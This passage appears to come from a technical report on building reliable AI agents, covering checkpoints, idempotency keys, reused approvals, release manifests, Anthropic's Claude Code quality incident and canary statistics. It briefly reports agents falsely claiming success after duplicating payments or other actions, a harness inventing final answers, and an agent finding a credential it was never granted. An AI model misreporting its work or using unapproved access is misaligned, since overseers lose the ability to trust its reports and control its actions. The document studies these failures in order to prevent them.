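In 2025, the lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish before it continued. This made Research slower but simpler to coordinate, and the end of each group is a convenient point to save progress because no searches are running. Anthropic gives no figures for how often runs failed or resumed successfully. Research is also an easy case because its agents mostly read, so repeating an action usually wastes a little money rather than, for example, refunding a customer twice.

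Anthropic has since changed where it keeps the saved state, at least in Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents. The first design put the harness and the agent's workspace, or sandbox, in one container, an isolated environment for running software. If either failed, the whole session was lost, according to notes on a conference talk from AI Engineer (2026). Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the replacement, in which the harness runs separately from the sandbox and the session is an append-only log, where software can add entries but not change old ones. A new copy of the harness can read the log and continue the session.

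### What a checkpoint must hold

An agent that changes things needs more than its conversation to resume safely.

| Saved item | Why the resumed run needs it |
|---|---|
| Messages | They contain the user's request and any limits on it |
| Tool results | The model can continue from what it found without repeating the calls |
| Pending action | The harness needs the exact request, its unique key and whether a result came back |
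| Approvals | The harness must know who approved which action, and whether the run has already used the approval |
| Budget spent | Otherwise every restart gives the run a fresh budget |
| Release manifest | The run can continue with the versions it started with |

Existing tools save only some of this. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents. The agent frameworks LangGraph and CrewAI save the conversation and workflow progress, but not the files the agent edits. Cline, a coding agent, saves files and task history but lets the user restore them separately. E2B, a sandbox service, saves a sandbox's files and memory, including running programs.

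Restoring only part of the saved state can combine files and task history that never existed together. Suppose an agent repairs a faulty file, tests it and records that the tests passed. If the user then restores the faulty version but keeps the newer task history, the agent may submit that version as tested. Saving a fingerprint of the file with the test result would let the harness detect the mismatch.

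Restoring a run from any of these checkpoints does not reverse payments it has made since. The harness should therefore restore the messages from the checkpoint but read the latest pending actions, approvals and spending from a separate log that a restore does not rewind.

### An $80 refund, paid twice

Suppose a customer paid $200 for an order and is owed $80 for a damaged item. The harness saved its last checkpoint just before the refund.

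1. The model requests an $80 refund, and the harness sends the request to the payment service.
2. The payment service pays the customer.
3. The connection drops before the harness can save the result, and the run stops.
4. The harness restarts from the checkpoint, which has no record of a refund.
5. The model requests the refund again, and the customer receives another $80.

The payment service has no reason to refuse, because $160 is still less than the customer paid.

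To prevent this, the harness first logs the intended refund as pending. It then attaches a unique key, often called an idempotency key, to the request so that the payment service can recognize a repeat. Stripe, a payment company, returns the original result if a key is repeated with the same details and an error if the details differ. When the run resumes, the harness checks any pending action with the payment service before the model takes another turn.

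| When the run stops | Harness's log | Payment service's record | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it records the refund | Nothing | No refund | Lets the model continue from the checkpoint |
| After recording, before sending | Pending | No refund | Sends the request with the saved key |
| After payment, before saving the result | Pending | Refund paid | Saves the result and continues |
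| After saving the result | Complete | Refund paid | Continues |

The log does little to prevent repeated actions without the other two measures. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 simulated business workflows in which a change succeeded but the confirmation never arrived. When agents simply retried, they duplicated the change in 53.3 percent of 960 trials. With a local log but no way to query the outside service, the rate was 51.7 percent, because the software still could not tell whether the change had gone through.

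Attaching keys to every change lowered the figure only to 45.4 percent, because only three of the 12 workflows used services that recognized the keys. Duplicates fell to zero in those three. Three more workflows were safe for other reasons, such as a database rule that rejected a repeated change. The main study used two small models, so its overall rates may not apply to stronger ones, but even a stronger model can't make a service recognize keys. If a service ignores them, the team may be able to add its own check before the call, like Nubank's guard against recent duplicate card orders.

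### When "no refund" means "not yet"

The payment service's record can be out of date. If a refund request is delayed on its way to the service, the harness may check the record, find no refund and send a second request just before the first one arrives.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents make this mistake. The experiment covered nine models and 25,930 runs in a sandbox with six simulated services, and compared each agent's actions with a complete record of what had taken effect. These are the results for the six strongest models, which had instructions to perform every action exactly once:

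| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action succeeded, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still in progress when the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

Strong models handled lost replies well because they checked whether the request had gone through before retrying. Checking failed when the request was still in progress, because there was no result to find yet. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw an ordinary success and had no reason to check.

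Waiting before the check helps if the team knows the longest possible delay. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds led to the right result in 99 percent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour led to the right result in only 84 percent, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Li proves that checking alone cannot guarantee a single execution unless the delay has a known limit. For example, a policy that always retries within an hour after finding nothing will duplicate a request that arrives after two hours, because the request looks the same as a lost one throughout that hour.

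A key avoids the problem because the second copy to arrive has no effect. When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". The harness should therefore create the key and attach it to every attempt, including the first.

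The team should also look for retries outside the harness, because many client libraries (ready-made code for calling a service) retry failed requests automatically. In Li's tests, such retries reduced the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72 to 50 percent. The team can't rely on the agent's own report to find duplicates, because agents reported success in 90 percent of the runs in which they duplicated something. To test the fix, a team can stop a run at each of the four points in the refund table and count the refunds in the payment service's test account.

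### When the model writes a different request

An ordinary program that restarts from the same state usually sends the same request again, but a language model may send a different one. This can happen even with its randomness setting at zero, because rounding differences in the hardware can change its output.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence*, using Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The agent paid twice in all ten trials in which it resumed from a checkpoint saved before the transfer, and in none of the ten trials without a restore. The bank did not reject the second transfer because the agent had generated a new reference number for it.

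A key that the harness creates and keeps in its log would prevent this particular failure, provided the harness can tell that the new request is a repeat. There are several ways to build a key so that it can:

- **From the arguments.** The harness calculates the key from the order, the amount and the reason. If the model first writes "damaged item" and later "item arrived damaged", the keys differ and the customer gets two refunds. Leaving out the reason creates the opposite problem, because two damaged items at $80 each would produce the same key and the customer would get only one refund.
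- **From the position in the run.** The key identifies the third action of run 812, for example. If the model sends an email first this time, the refund becomes the fourth action and gets a new key.
- **From the business purpose.** The key identifies the refund for return 5512. It stays the same however the model words the request, but the company needs a record for each return, and the harness has to take the number from that record.

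The third method is the safest for refunds, but the model could choose a different action after the restore, such as giving the customer $80 in store credit. That request goes to another tool, so the payment service's key cannot block it. The harness therefore has to settle the pending refund and add the result to the conversation before the model's next turn.

### Replaying a choice or starting a branch

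When a run resumes, the harness can replay the saved model outputs and tool results up to the point of failure, then let the model continue. It can also start a branch from an earlier checkpoint, where the model makes new choices and the harness records them separately.

Replay is the better default after a crash, because the crash gives no reason to change the decision. It also avoids paying for the same model calls again. Branching is useful when the decision was wrong or someone wants to try another approach. The new branch must account for everything the old one did outside the agent. If staff decide that the customer should have received only $50, a branch that starts before the refund must include the $80 already refunded. Otherwise the agent will pay another $50.

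ACRFence is a proposed design that would choose between the two automatically. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same as a recorded one, the system would return the saved result. If it differed in substance, for example by naming a new recipient, the system would block it until someone explicitly started a branch. Zheng and colleagues have not built or tested the design, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request. For refunds, ordinary code can compare the return number, amount and recipient instead.

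A team can't assume that its framework saves progress correctly or resumes without repeating an action. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks without using a language model, so any repeated work came from the frameworks themselves. After a forced shutdown, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as complete. CrewAI also repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. LlamaIndex Workflows explicitly leaves it to developers to make earlier work safe to repeat. LangGraph also mishandled branching. When a test returned to a pause and gave a different answer, LangGraph saved the new answer but used the old one. If a reviewer went back and changed an approval to a refusal, the new branch could still follow the approval.

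### Old approvals in a restored run

An approval saved in a checkpoint can look unused after the agent has acted on it. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this in LangGraph with a workflow that paid an invoice and checked the receipt in one step. LangGraph saves progress only when a step is complete, so a failure during the receipt check returned the run to just after the approval, and the agent paid again under the same approval. Putting the payment in its own step makes this less likely, but the run can still fail between the payment and the save, so the payment also needs an idempotency key.

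A service that accepts approvals should keep its own list of those already used. In the ACRFence experiment, a simulated service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used approval in both attempts. When it kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse.

Two processes can also resume the same approved run at once, for example when a queue delivers the job twice. Khan started several processes that all resumed one paused run. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action. The fix was to make each process claim the approval in a shared database before doing anything, so that only one could proceed.

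Asking for approval again after every restore is a poor solution because it adds to reviewers' work and a second approval could authorize a second payment. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent obtains approval, authorizes payment to one supplier, then returns to an earlier checkpoint to compare another supplier. The original approval should still count, but the agent must not pay the second supplier under it. The log therefore has to link each approval to a particular purchase and record what the agent has already done with it, because a list of calls and approvals alone isn't enough to distinguish a repeated request from a new one.

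An unused approval can also become outdated. For example, someone may have approved sending a confidential file to a list of employees, one of whom has since left. Before acting on a restored approval, the harness should recheck the facts the approval depended on. If any have changed, it should ask the reviewer again.

### What restoring an agent cannot repair

A checkpoint also preserves the agent's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The runs came from two public collections and involved answering questions and writing programs. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the whole record and identified the earliest error that led to the failure. The researchers have not yet had people check a sample of these judgments, but 88 of the runs already had human labels of the decisive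 mistake. Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 59 percent of those runs.

Restoring the agent to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Where timing could be measured, half of the errors arose in the first 18 percent of the run, so a recent checkpoint is likely to contain the error already. In 34 runs, an agent or the harness responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the mistaken information. A team that restores a run after such an error also needs to correct the plan or the false belief.

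Outside errors are another reason to save progress. In the study, the model provider's content filter caused a crash in 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the full collection. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A better harness would have marked each run as unfinished and saved it, so that someone could deal with the blocked request and continue.

Because 92 of the 95 runs never touched a shared or outside system, the study can't measure how often restored agents repeat actions. For that, Wang and colleagues cite results from Li and UndoBench. They recommend staging actions that can wait, which means holding them until the system has checked them together. They don't measure how much this helps, but the reasoning is sound, because nobody has to undo an action that the system hasn't carried out.

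For the $80 refund, the harness could put the request in an outbox, a queue of requests that a separate program sends later. If the harness saves the outbox entry and the checkpoint in one database transaction, either both exist after a crash or neither does. Staff can also delete a mistaken refund before the program sends it. The program can still crash after the payment but before recording it, so the request needs the same unique key.

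### Which version should a paused run use?

An update can break a run even if nothing crashes. Research's agents run almost continuously, so some are always partway through a task when Anthropic releases a new version. Anthropic uses what it calls rainbow deployments, which keep the old and new versions running side by side while traffic gradually moves to the new one, so a run in progress can finish on the version it started with. Canary releases serve a different purpose, which is to limit how many users a bad version affects.

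Resuming on the old version is usually safest, because its prompts and tools match the checkpoint. If the old refund tool took dollars and the new one takes cents, a saved request for "80" would become a refund of 80 cents. The release manifest should also include the framework version, since two faults in how LangGraph resumed runs appeared in one series of releases and were gone in a later one.

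Keeping old versions available takes money and effort. If a team releases a new version every day and a run can wait up to seven days for approval, each version has to stay available for eight days, one to accept new runs and seven more for the last of them to finish. The team would then have eight versions running at once. A shorter time limit for approval would reduce that number.

If the old version can't be used because it has a security fault or the provider has retired its model, the team should settle any pending action, convert the checkpoint to the new format and start a branch on the new version. It also needs to test the new model with the existing harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, the most text it can take in at once. Anthropic added context resets to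 the harness to prevent this, but later found that Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem. If the team can't test the new model with the harness, a person should finish the task.

A run should always use the current permissions and safety limits, even when the rest of it stays on an old version. If the company lowered its refund limit to $50 while the run was waiting, the harness should not then send an $80 refund that the old rules allowed. Zheng and colleagues also require the harness to check each call entirely under the old rules or entirely under the new ones. Otherwise a refund could satisfy the old limit on amounts and the new rule on who must approve it, even though neither full set of rules would have allowed it.

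## Six weeks of worse answers from Claude Code: versioning prompts, settings and policies

To return to an earlier release, a team must know everything that release contained, not just which model it used. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's postmortem of April 23, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, did not change. Companies that called the model directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

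### The three changes

| Change | Purpose | In effect, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorten waits that made the app look frozen | March 4 to April 7 | Users complained |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | Make it faster and cheaper to resume a session | March 26 to April 10 | Users complained, and engineers needed over a week to confirm the cause |
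| Prompt line limiting text length | Make the new model Opus 4.7 less wordy | April 16 to 20 | Engineers ran broader tests during the investigation |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Anthropic announced the change to medium, and Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, said that a dialog had told users about it and let them opt out. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium.

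The April 7 reversal covered only Team and Enterprise plans and customers who paid through the API or a cloud provider, according to the release note quoted in AI Tool Briefing's *Claude's Hidden Performance Cut*. claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* says Pro and Max subscribers on the 4.6 models returned to high effort on April 22, two days after the date by which Anthropic says it had resolved all three issues. A Max subscriber who kept the default could therefore have had medium effort for seven weeks.

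The second change concerned prompt caching, which makes recently processed text cheaper to reuse. A session's cached text has usually expired after an hour without activity, so the next request must process the whole conversation at full price. Anthropic's engineers meant to clear the old reasoning once at that point, then keep all new reasoning as usual. Because of a bug, the harness sent the instruction to clear old reasoning with every later request in the session. Claude could still see its edits but not its reasons for making them, and it became forgetful and repetitive. If the user sent a message while a tool was running, Claude lost even its reasoning about the current step.

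Each clearing also changed the text, so the cached copy no longer matched. This wasted tokens, which the change was meant to save, and Anthropic believes it is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The third change was an addition to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code sends with every request. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic wrote the line for Opus 4.7, but it also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

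### Why the cause was hard to find

Two users who complained on the same day could have had different problems. On April 1, one might have had only the lower effort setting, while another had also triggered the bug by returning to a session left idle over lunch. A third, who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle, would have noticed nothing. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

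An average over all sessions can hide a serious fault in a few of them. Suppose 5 percent of sessions resume after an idle hour, and the bug raises their failure rate from 10 to 30 percent. The overall rate rises only from 10 to 11 percent (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 30).

Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only for Anthropic's staff and changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

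The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which few automated tests would include. A team can test for the bug without waiting by setting the test's clock forward just over an hour, then sending three more messages. The harness should clear the old reasoning before the first message and keep the new reasoning through the third.

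Anthropic later ran its code-review tool on the faulty changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging for automated review, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the tool flags sound code.

Tests of answer quality can also miss a change because the tasks are too easy. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran one model at low, medium and high effort on a small coding task and ten maths and counting problems. All 18 runs got full marks, and the only visible difference was time. Saxton warns that this result doesn't show how effort affects long, hard work. It does illustrate that if the old release already scores 100 percent on a test set, that test set can't measure what higher effort adds.

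Logs of an agent's actions can show a change that doesn't appear in test scores. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first toward editing it right away. A team could track how many files its agent reads before the first edit. They can count this without grading the agent's answers, although the number may also fall because the tasks have become simpler.

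### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks before release and found no loss in quality. During the investigation, its engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, a method called ablation. If the agent scores higher without a line, that line was probably hurting its performance. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit.

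A drop that small is easy to miss. Suppose an agent passes 80 percent of test runs with the old prompt and 77 percent with the new one. With 200 runs of each, the measured difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so the real drop of 3 points would disappear in the noise. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, the team needs about

7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

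runs with each prompt. Running the same tasks with both prompts and comparing them task by task can lower that number.

Testing many lines can also produce false alarms. If a team removes 40 lines in turn and runs ten tests each time, it makes 400 comparisons, and about 20 will look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Anthropic doesn't say how many lines or tasks it tested. The drop appeared with two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing the line was the right decision even without certainty, because it had little downside beyond some extra words.

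Removing lines one at a time can also miss harm that comes from a combination of them. If two lines both ask for brevity, removing either one may change nothing because the other still applies. Anthropic says the length limit hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes". Testing every pair among 40 lines would take 780 comparisons, so removing all the lines added since the last good release and then restoring them one by one is more practical.

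The conflicting instructions may not be in the same file. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes requests that contained both an instruction to "leave documentation as appropriate" and an instruction not to add comments. These conflicts arose between the system prompt, separate instruction files called skills, and users' requests, so a team that versions only its system prompt can't trace them.

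### An example manifest

The table compares release manifests for three coding sessions. The entries for effort, context handling and experiments follow Anthropic's account, and the others are only examples.

| Item | User's session, March 3 | User's session, March 30 | Staff session, March 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Opus 4.6, with its exact identifier | Same | Same |
| Model for subagents | Haiku, with its exact identifier | Same | Same |
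| Reasoning effort | High | Medium | Medium |
| Prompt module: coding rules | Version 12 | Same | Same |
| Prompt module: writing style | Version 7 | Same | Same |
| Tool descriptions | Fingerprint 81c4 | Same | Same |
| Context handling | Keep all reasoning | Clear old reasoning after an idle hour | Clear old reasoning after an idle hour |
| Permissions | Read and edit the project; run shell commands | Same | Same |
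| Approval rules | Ask before shell commands | Same | Same |
| Experiments | None | None | Message queue; display of reasoning |
| Test set | Version 14 | Same | Same |

The two user sessions differ only in effort and context handling. An engineer could restore each one separately and see which symptoms disappeared. The context handling entry also shows that the test needs a session with an idle hour. The staff session differs from the user's session on the same day only in its experiments, so the engineer should turn those off before concluding that the fault can't be reproduced.

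Subagents need their own row because they may run on a different model from the main agent. InfoQ reports complaints that Claude Code delegated work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected, and that users could see this only in detailed logs.

A manifest lists what the team intended, so it would not have revealed the bug. The entry would still have read "clear old reasoning after an idle hour" while the harness was clearing it on every turn. The harness should therefore also log the settings it actually sends, which in this case would have included the clearing instruction in one request after another. Storing the manifest's identifier with each run and complaint would let engineers count complaints by release.

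The comparison is less useful when a release changes many things together. Claude Code's release notes for April 16 list Opus 4.7, a new effort level and wider access to auto mode, and the length limit in the prompt arrived the same day. If a team can switch four changes on and off independently, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 received the length limit without the new model, so comparing their results before and after the release would have helped separate the effects of the two. Shipping the length limit a week before or after the model would have made this easier.

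### Versioning what the agent may do

The same April release let Max subscribers use auto mode with Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic. In May, Anthropic extended auto mode to the Pro plan. Both updates affected who decides whether a command runs. If an agent deletes the wrong files after such an update, an investigator needs to know which approval rules applied as well as which prompt the model had.

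Like a reworded prompt, a changed permission or approval rule is therefore a release. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, call such changes authority drift. A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. It can show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval. AgentRiskBOM extends this list with the agent's permissions, credentials, memory, approval gates, logs, emergency stop and fingerprints of its prompts. The fingerprints let reviewers see that a prompt has changed without the company having to publish it.

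Dutta and Moharir wrote these records for 13 open-source agents, then made 33 changes to them, such as adding a tool, removing an approval gate or turning off a log. Their program identified all 33, but each change altered a field that the program was built to compare. The result shows that the comparison is easy once the record is correct. The program would have missed the Railway token that the PocketOS agent found, since nobody had listed that token among the agent's credentials.

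The software also gives each agent a risk score. Two ways of calculating the score put agents in the same risk category only 46 percent of the time, so a team shouldn't use the score to approve releases automatically. A list of changed permissions is more useful to a reviewer.

Ge and colleagues note that AgentRiskBOM supports a review but does not enforce its decision or check what the running agent does. A team can close part of this gap by having the harness load its permissions directly from the approved manifest. An engineer who wants to add a refund tool has to change the manifest, and the deployment software can refuse the change until the owner of the payment system approves it.

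Tools that outside companies run need a separate check, because their owners can change them at any time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording each tool server's version, fingerprint, permissions and last audit date, but this is only a concept so far. The harness could calculate a fingerprint of the tool descriptions at the start of each run and hold the run if it differs from the approved one. This would catch a reworded description, but not a change in what the tool does if its description stays the same.

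Changes that reduce an agent's authority can follow a faster process. If staff discover that an agent can read salary data, they should remove the access at once and review the change afterward. A later rollback must not restore that access. The team can bring back the old prompts and settings but should keep every restriction it has added since.

### When the provider changes the model

A team that uses a hosted model can't guarantee that the model named in its manifest will remain available. The March 4 release of Claude Code removed Opus 4 and 4.1 for customers using Anthropic's own API, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*. Users who had pinned one of these models to avoid automatic changes were moved to Opus 4.6 anyway. They couldn't roll back within that service because it no longer offered the model in their old manifest.

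Old settings may also be invalid on a replacement model or mean something different. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that developers could turn off thinking on Opus 5 at high effort or below, but can't on Opus 5.5. An application that shows users the model's text between tool calls also stops showing it until its developers change a display setting. The manifest should give the actual effort level, such as "medium", because "default" can refer to different levels on different models. The quality of the work may differ between models even at the same level, so the team has to rerun its tests, as Nubank did when it changed models.

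Some providers offer model names that always point to the newest version. A manifest with such a name can stay the same while the model changes, so the team should use the exact identifier wherever one exists. The team can also run a fixed set of tests every day on an unchanged release. If the scores change by more than they usually do from day to day, the cause is probably something the manifest doesn't record, such as a change on the provider's servers.

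A team can't roll back to a release whose model has been withdrawn, so it needs a substitute. It can record each model's retirement date in the manifest and test the successor well before then. For important work, it can keep a second release ready on another provider's model, though that release needs its own prompts and regular tests. A model with downloadable weights can stay available as long as the team can run it. If none of these is ready, the team can only send new cases back to staff.

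### Whether Anthropic's remedies held

In April, Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, keep removing lines to measure their effect, and make prompt changes easier to review. Changes meant for one model would apply only to that model. More staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. Any change that might make Claude less capable would get broader tests, a gradual rollout and a soak period (a trial long enough for slow problems to appear). Anthropic also reset subscribers' usage limits and said it would improve its code-review tool.

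In July, Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. This is the best evidence that the prompt controls lasted. Limiting the cut to newer models fits the promise about model-specific changes, and the size of the cut suggests that engineers had kept questioning individual lines. But Anthropic had also found no loss before it released the length limit, so the strength of this evidence depends on how much the tests had improved since then.

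Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates*, counts 53 changes in one September release, 39 of them bug fixes, and highlights a series of repairs to prompt caching. Caching was still causing faults five months after Anthropic had fixed the April bug. Fixing these faults is a good sign, but if users report a decline the day after a release with 53 changes, the cause is hard to find.

That month, Anthropic also began letting customers set a maximum effort level and test a plugin, an add-on for Claude Code, by comparing results with and without it, according to its *whats new*. Neither feature would have prevented the problems in March, when effort was too low and the fault was in Claude Code itself.

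Customers still can't easily check the system prompt themselves. After Anthropic announced that it had removed the length limit, a Reddit user said that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt. InfoQ overstates the evidence when it treats the success of this user's workaround as confirmation that the length limit had lowered quality. The workaround targeted five different faults, and the report comes from one person. If Anthropic published a manifest with each release, customers could settle such a question by comparing two versions.

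LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers needed information during the incident, rather than a detailed explanation weeks later. This matters most for companies that run Claude Code unattended, because an automated process may build several more steps on a bad answer before anyone notices. There is little public evidence of how Anthropic has carried out its remaining promises, such as data on how many staff use the public version or how often a soak period has stopped a bad change.

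## LinkedIn's support agent: comparing releases, slice by slice

A gradual rollout protects users only if the team can tell that the new release is worse than the old one while few people have it. LinkedIn has to make this judgment often because its customer-support agent can change every week. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company prepares and releases these changes, and reports a two-week experiment that compared the new agent with an older one.

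### An agent that changes every week

The agent answers questions about LinkedIn's products, handles cancellations and sends other cases to the right group of staff. During each round of changes, LinkedIn keeps the model, GPT-4o-mini, fixed and varies the prompt and the retrieval settings, which control how the agent finds help articles.

A program develops the prompts by a process modeled on evolution. A language model first writes a set of prompts from LinkedIn's business rules. The program scores them on test cases, keeps the best, blends pairs of them, makes small changes and repeats the process. It rejects any prompt that breaks a business rule, even if the prompt produces good answers. LinkedIn then checks the winning version offline and releases it in stages. If the live measurements get worse, LinkedIn can return to the previous version.

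Wang and colleagues' offline tests are small. They tested prompt evolution on 30 examples, and the best prompt's accuracy rose from 66.7 to 73.3 percent, or from 20 correct answers to 22. In another test, which used 100 support interactions, each run several times, a judge model found unsupported claims in less than 0.1 percent of the full agent's answers, compared with 4.8 to 6.2 percent for simpler designs. Showing that a rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 independent answers without a failure, and repeated answers to the same 100 customers are not independent. The agent probably did improve, but the test can't support such a precise figure.

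Offline scores can also favor the wrong version. The technology company T-Tech trained two versions of an agent that answers questions about its referral program. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 74.2 percent of comparisons, excluding ties, a judge model preferred the version that imitated staff's answer templates. In a nine-day trial with customers, that version closed 78.6 percent of conversations without staff, while the other closed 84.4 percent.

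LinkedIn first tries new ways of running the agent in new workflows with little traffic. Because these workflows produce few results and have no earlier release to compare against, they are useful for finding obvious faults and checking that the measurements work, but small improvements are hard to detect in them.

Rolling back a prompt would not remove bad content from the agent's search index, and rebuilding the index takes hours. LinkedIn therefore made it possible to redirect searches to a pool of content that it knows is safe, which cut recovery time to minutes.

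### The two-week experiment

LinkedIn randomly assigned half of its users to each agent for the whole experiment, so returning users always got the same one.

| Outcome | Older agent | New agent | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and technical questions resolved without staff | 33.7% | 42.7% | +9.0 (8.4 to 9.6) |
| Cancellations completed without staff | 61.9% | 66.6% | +4.8 (3.8 to 5.7) |
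| Cases sent to the right group of staff | 38.2% | 68.8% | +30.6 (23.6 to 37.6) |

The other two results are live, but LinkedIn measured the largest gain in a test on a fixed set of labeled cases, with 356 decisions by each agent. That test is good evidence that the new agent sorts those cases better, but the improvement for current customers could be larger or smaller.

The older agent had a handwritten prompt, a fixed search procedure and occasional human quality checks. The new one had an evolved prompt, could decide for itself when to search, and came with the system of regular updates. The experiment supports replacing the old arrangement with the new one, but it can't show which change helped. It also can't show that any particular weekly update was an improvement, because LinkedIn would have to compare that update with the previous week's release.

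For product and technical questions, LinkedIn counted 35,867 users of the older agent and 34,334 of the new one. If users were split evenly, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 million experiments. The new agent may have classified requests differently, so that fewer of its users counted as asking such a question. The two groups might then differ in more than the agent they used. Wang and colleagues do not discuss the gap.

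Users of the new agent also had more conversations each, 1.33 compared with 1.20. As a result, the number of conversations per 100 users that the agent did not resolve by itself fell only from 79 to 76, despite the 9-point gain. People may have found the new agent more useful and asked it more questions, or they may have had to return with the same problem. Counting repeat contacts would help distinguish the two. T-Tech's chosen agent closed 80.8 percent of conversations without staff, compared with 63.3 percent for a scripted bot. Repeat contact within 48 hours was also lower, at 28.9 percent compared with 34.1 percent, so the agent was probably not closing more conversations only for customers to come back.

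LinkedIn had planned to run the experiment for four weeks but stopped after two, when the results were clear. A team that checks its results repeatedly and stops at the first good one will often be misled by chance. LinkedIn therefore used stricter thresholds, which spread the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive over all the checks. This made the early result statistically sound, but stopping early left less time for slow problems to appear. A customer whose cancellation failed, for example, might not notice until the next monthly bill.

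### How many runs a canary needs

Most teams have far less traffic than LinkedIn, and a canary receives only a small part of it. Suppose the current release fails in 2 percent of runs and the team wants to know if a new one fails in 3 percent. For the same 80 percent chance of detection as in the Claude Code example, it needs about

7.84 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

runs of each release. If the agent handles 10,000 runs a day and the canary gets 1 percent of them, as Nubank's new versions did, this takes 38 days. A team that releases every week would have replaced the version five times by then.

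The team can shorten the wait by comparing the canary with all the runs of the current release, which happen anyway. With 99 times as many runs on the current release, the canary needs about 2,300 runs, or 23 days. Giving the canary 10 percent of traffic cuts this to two and a half days but exposes ten times as many users a day to any fault. Either way, the team should compare runs from the same days, because the mix of requests can change from week to week.

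Large faults show up much sooner. If the new release fails in 10 percent of runs instead of 2 percent, about 130 runs of each release are enough to detect the difference, and collecting them takes less than two days even at 1 percent of traffic.

Airbnb's support assistant shows how uncertain an early canary result can be. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced a single model with two, one that decides what to do and a smaller one that writes the reply. At the 5 percent stage, 1,346 users had the new assistant and 1,328 had the old one. The share of users who solved their problem without staff appeared to rise by 5.1 points, with a 95 percent interval of −2 to +12. A larger test, with about 139,000 sessions in each group, put the gain at about 1.8 points. The canary's estimate was nearly three times the later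 figure, although its interval included that figure. A team that widens only the releases with impressive canary results should expect such overestimates, because it will tend to select those whose results chance had inflated.

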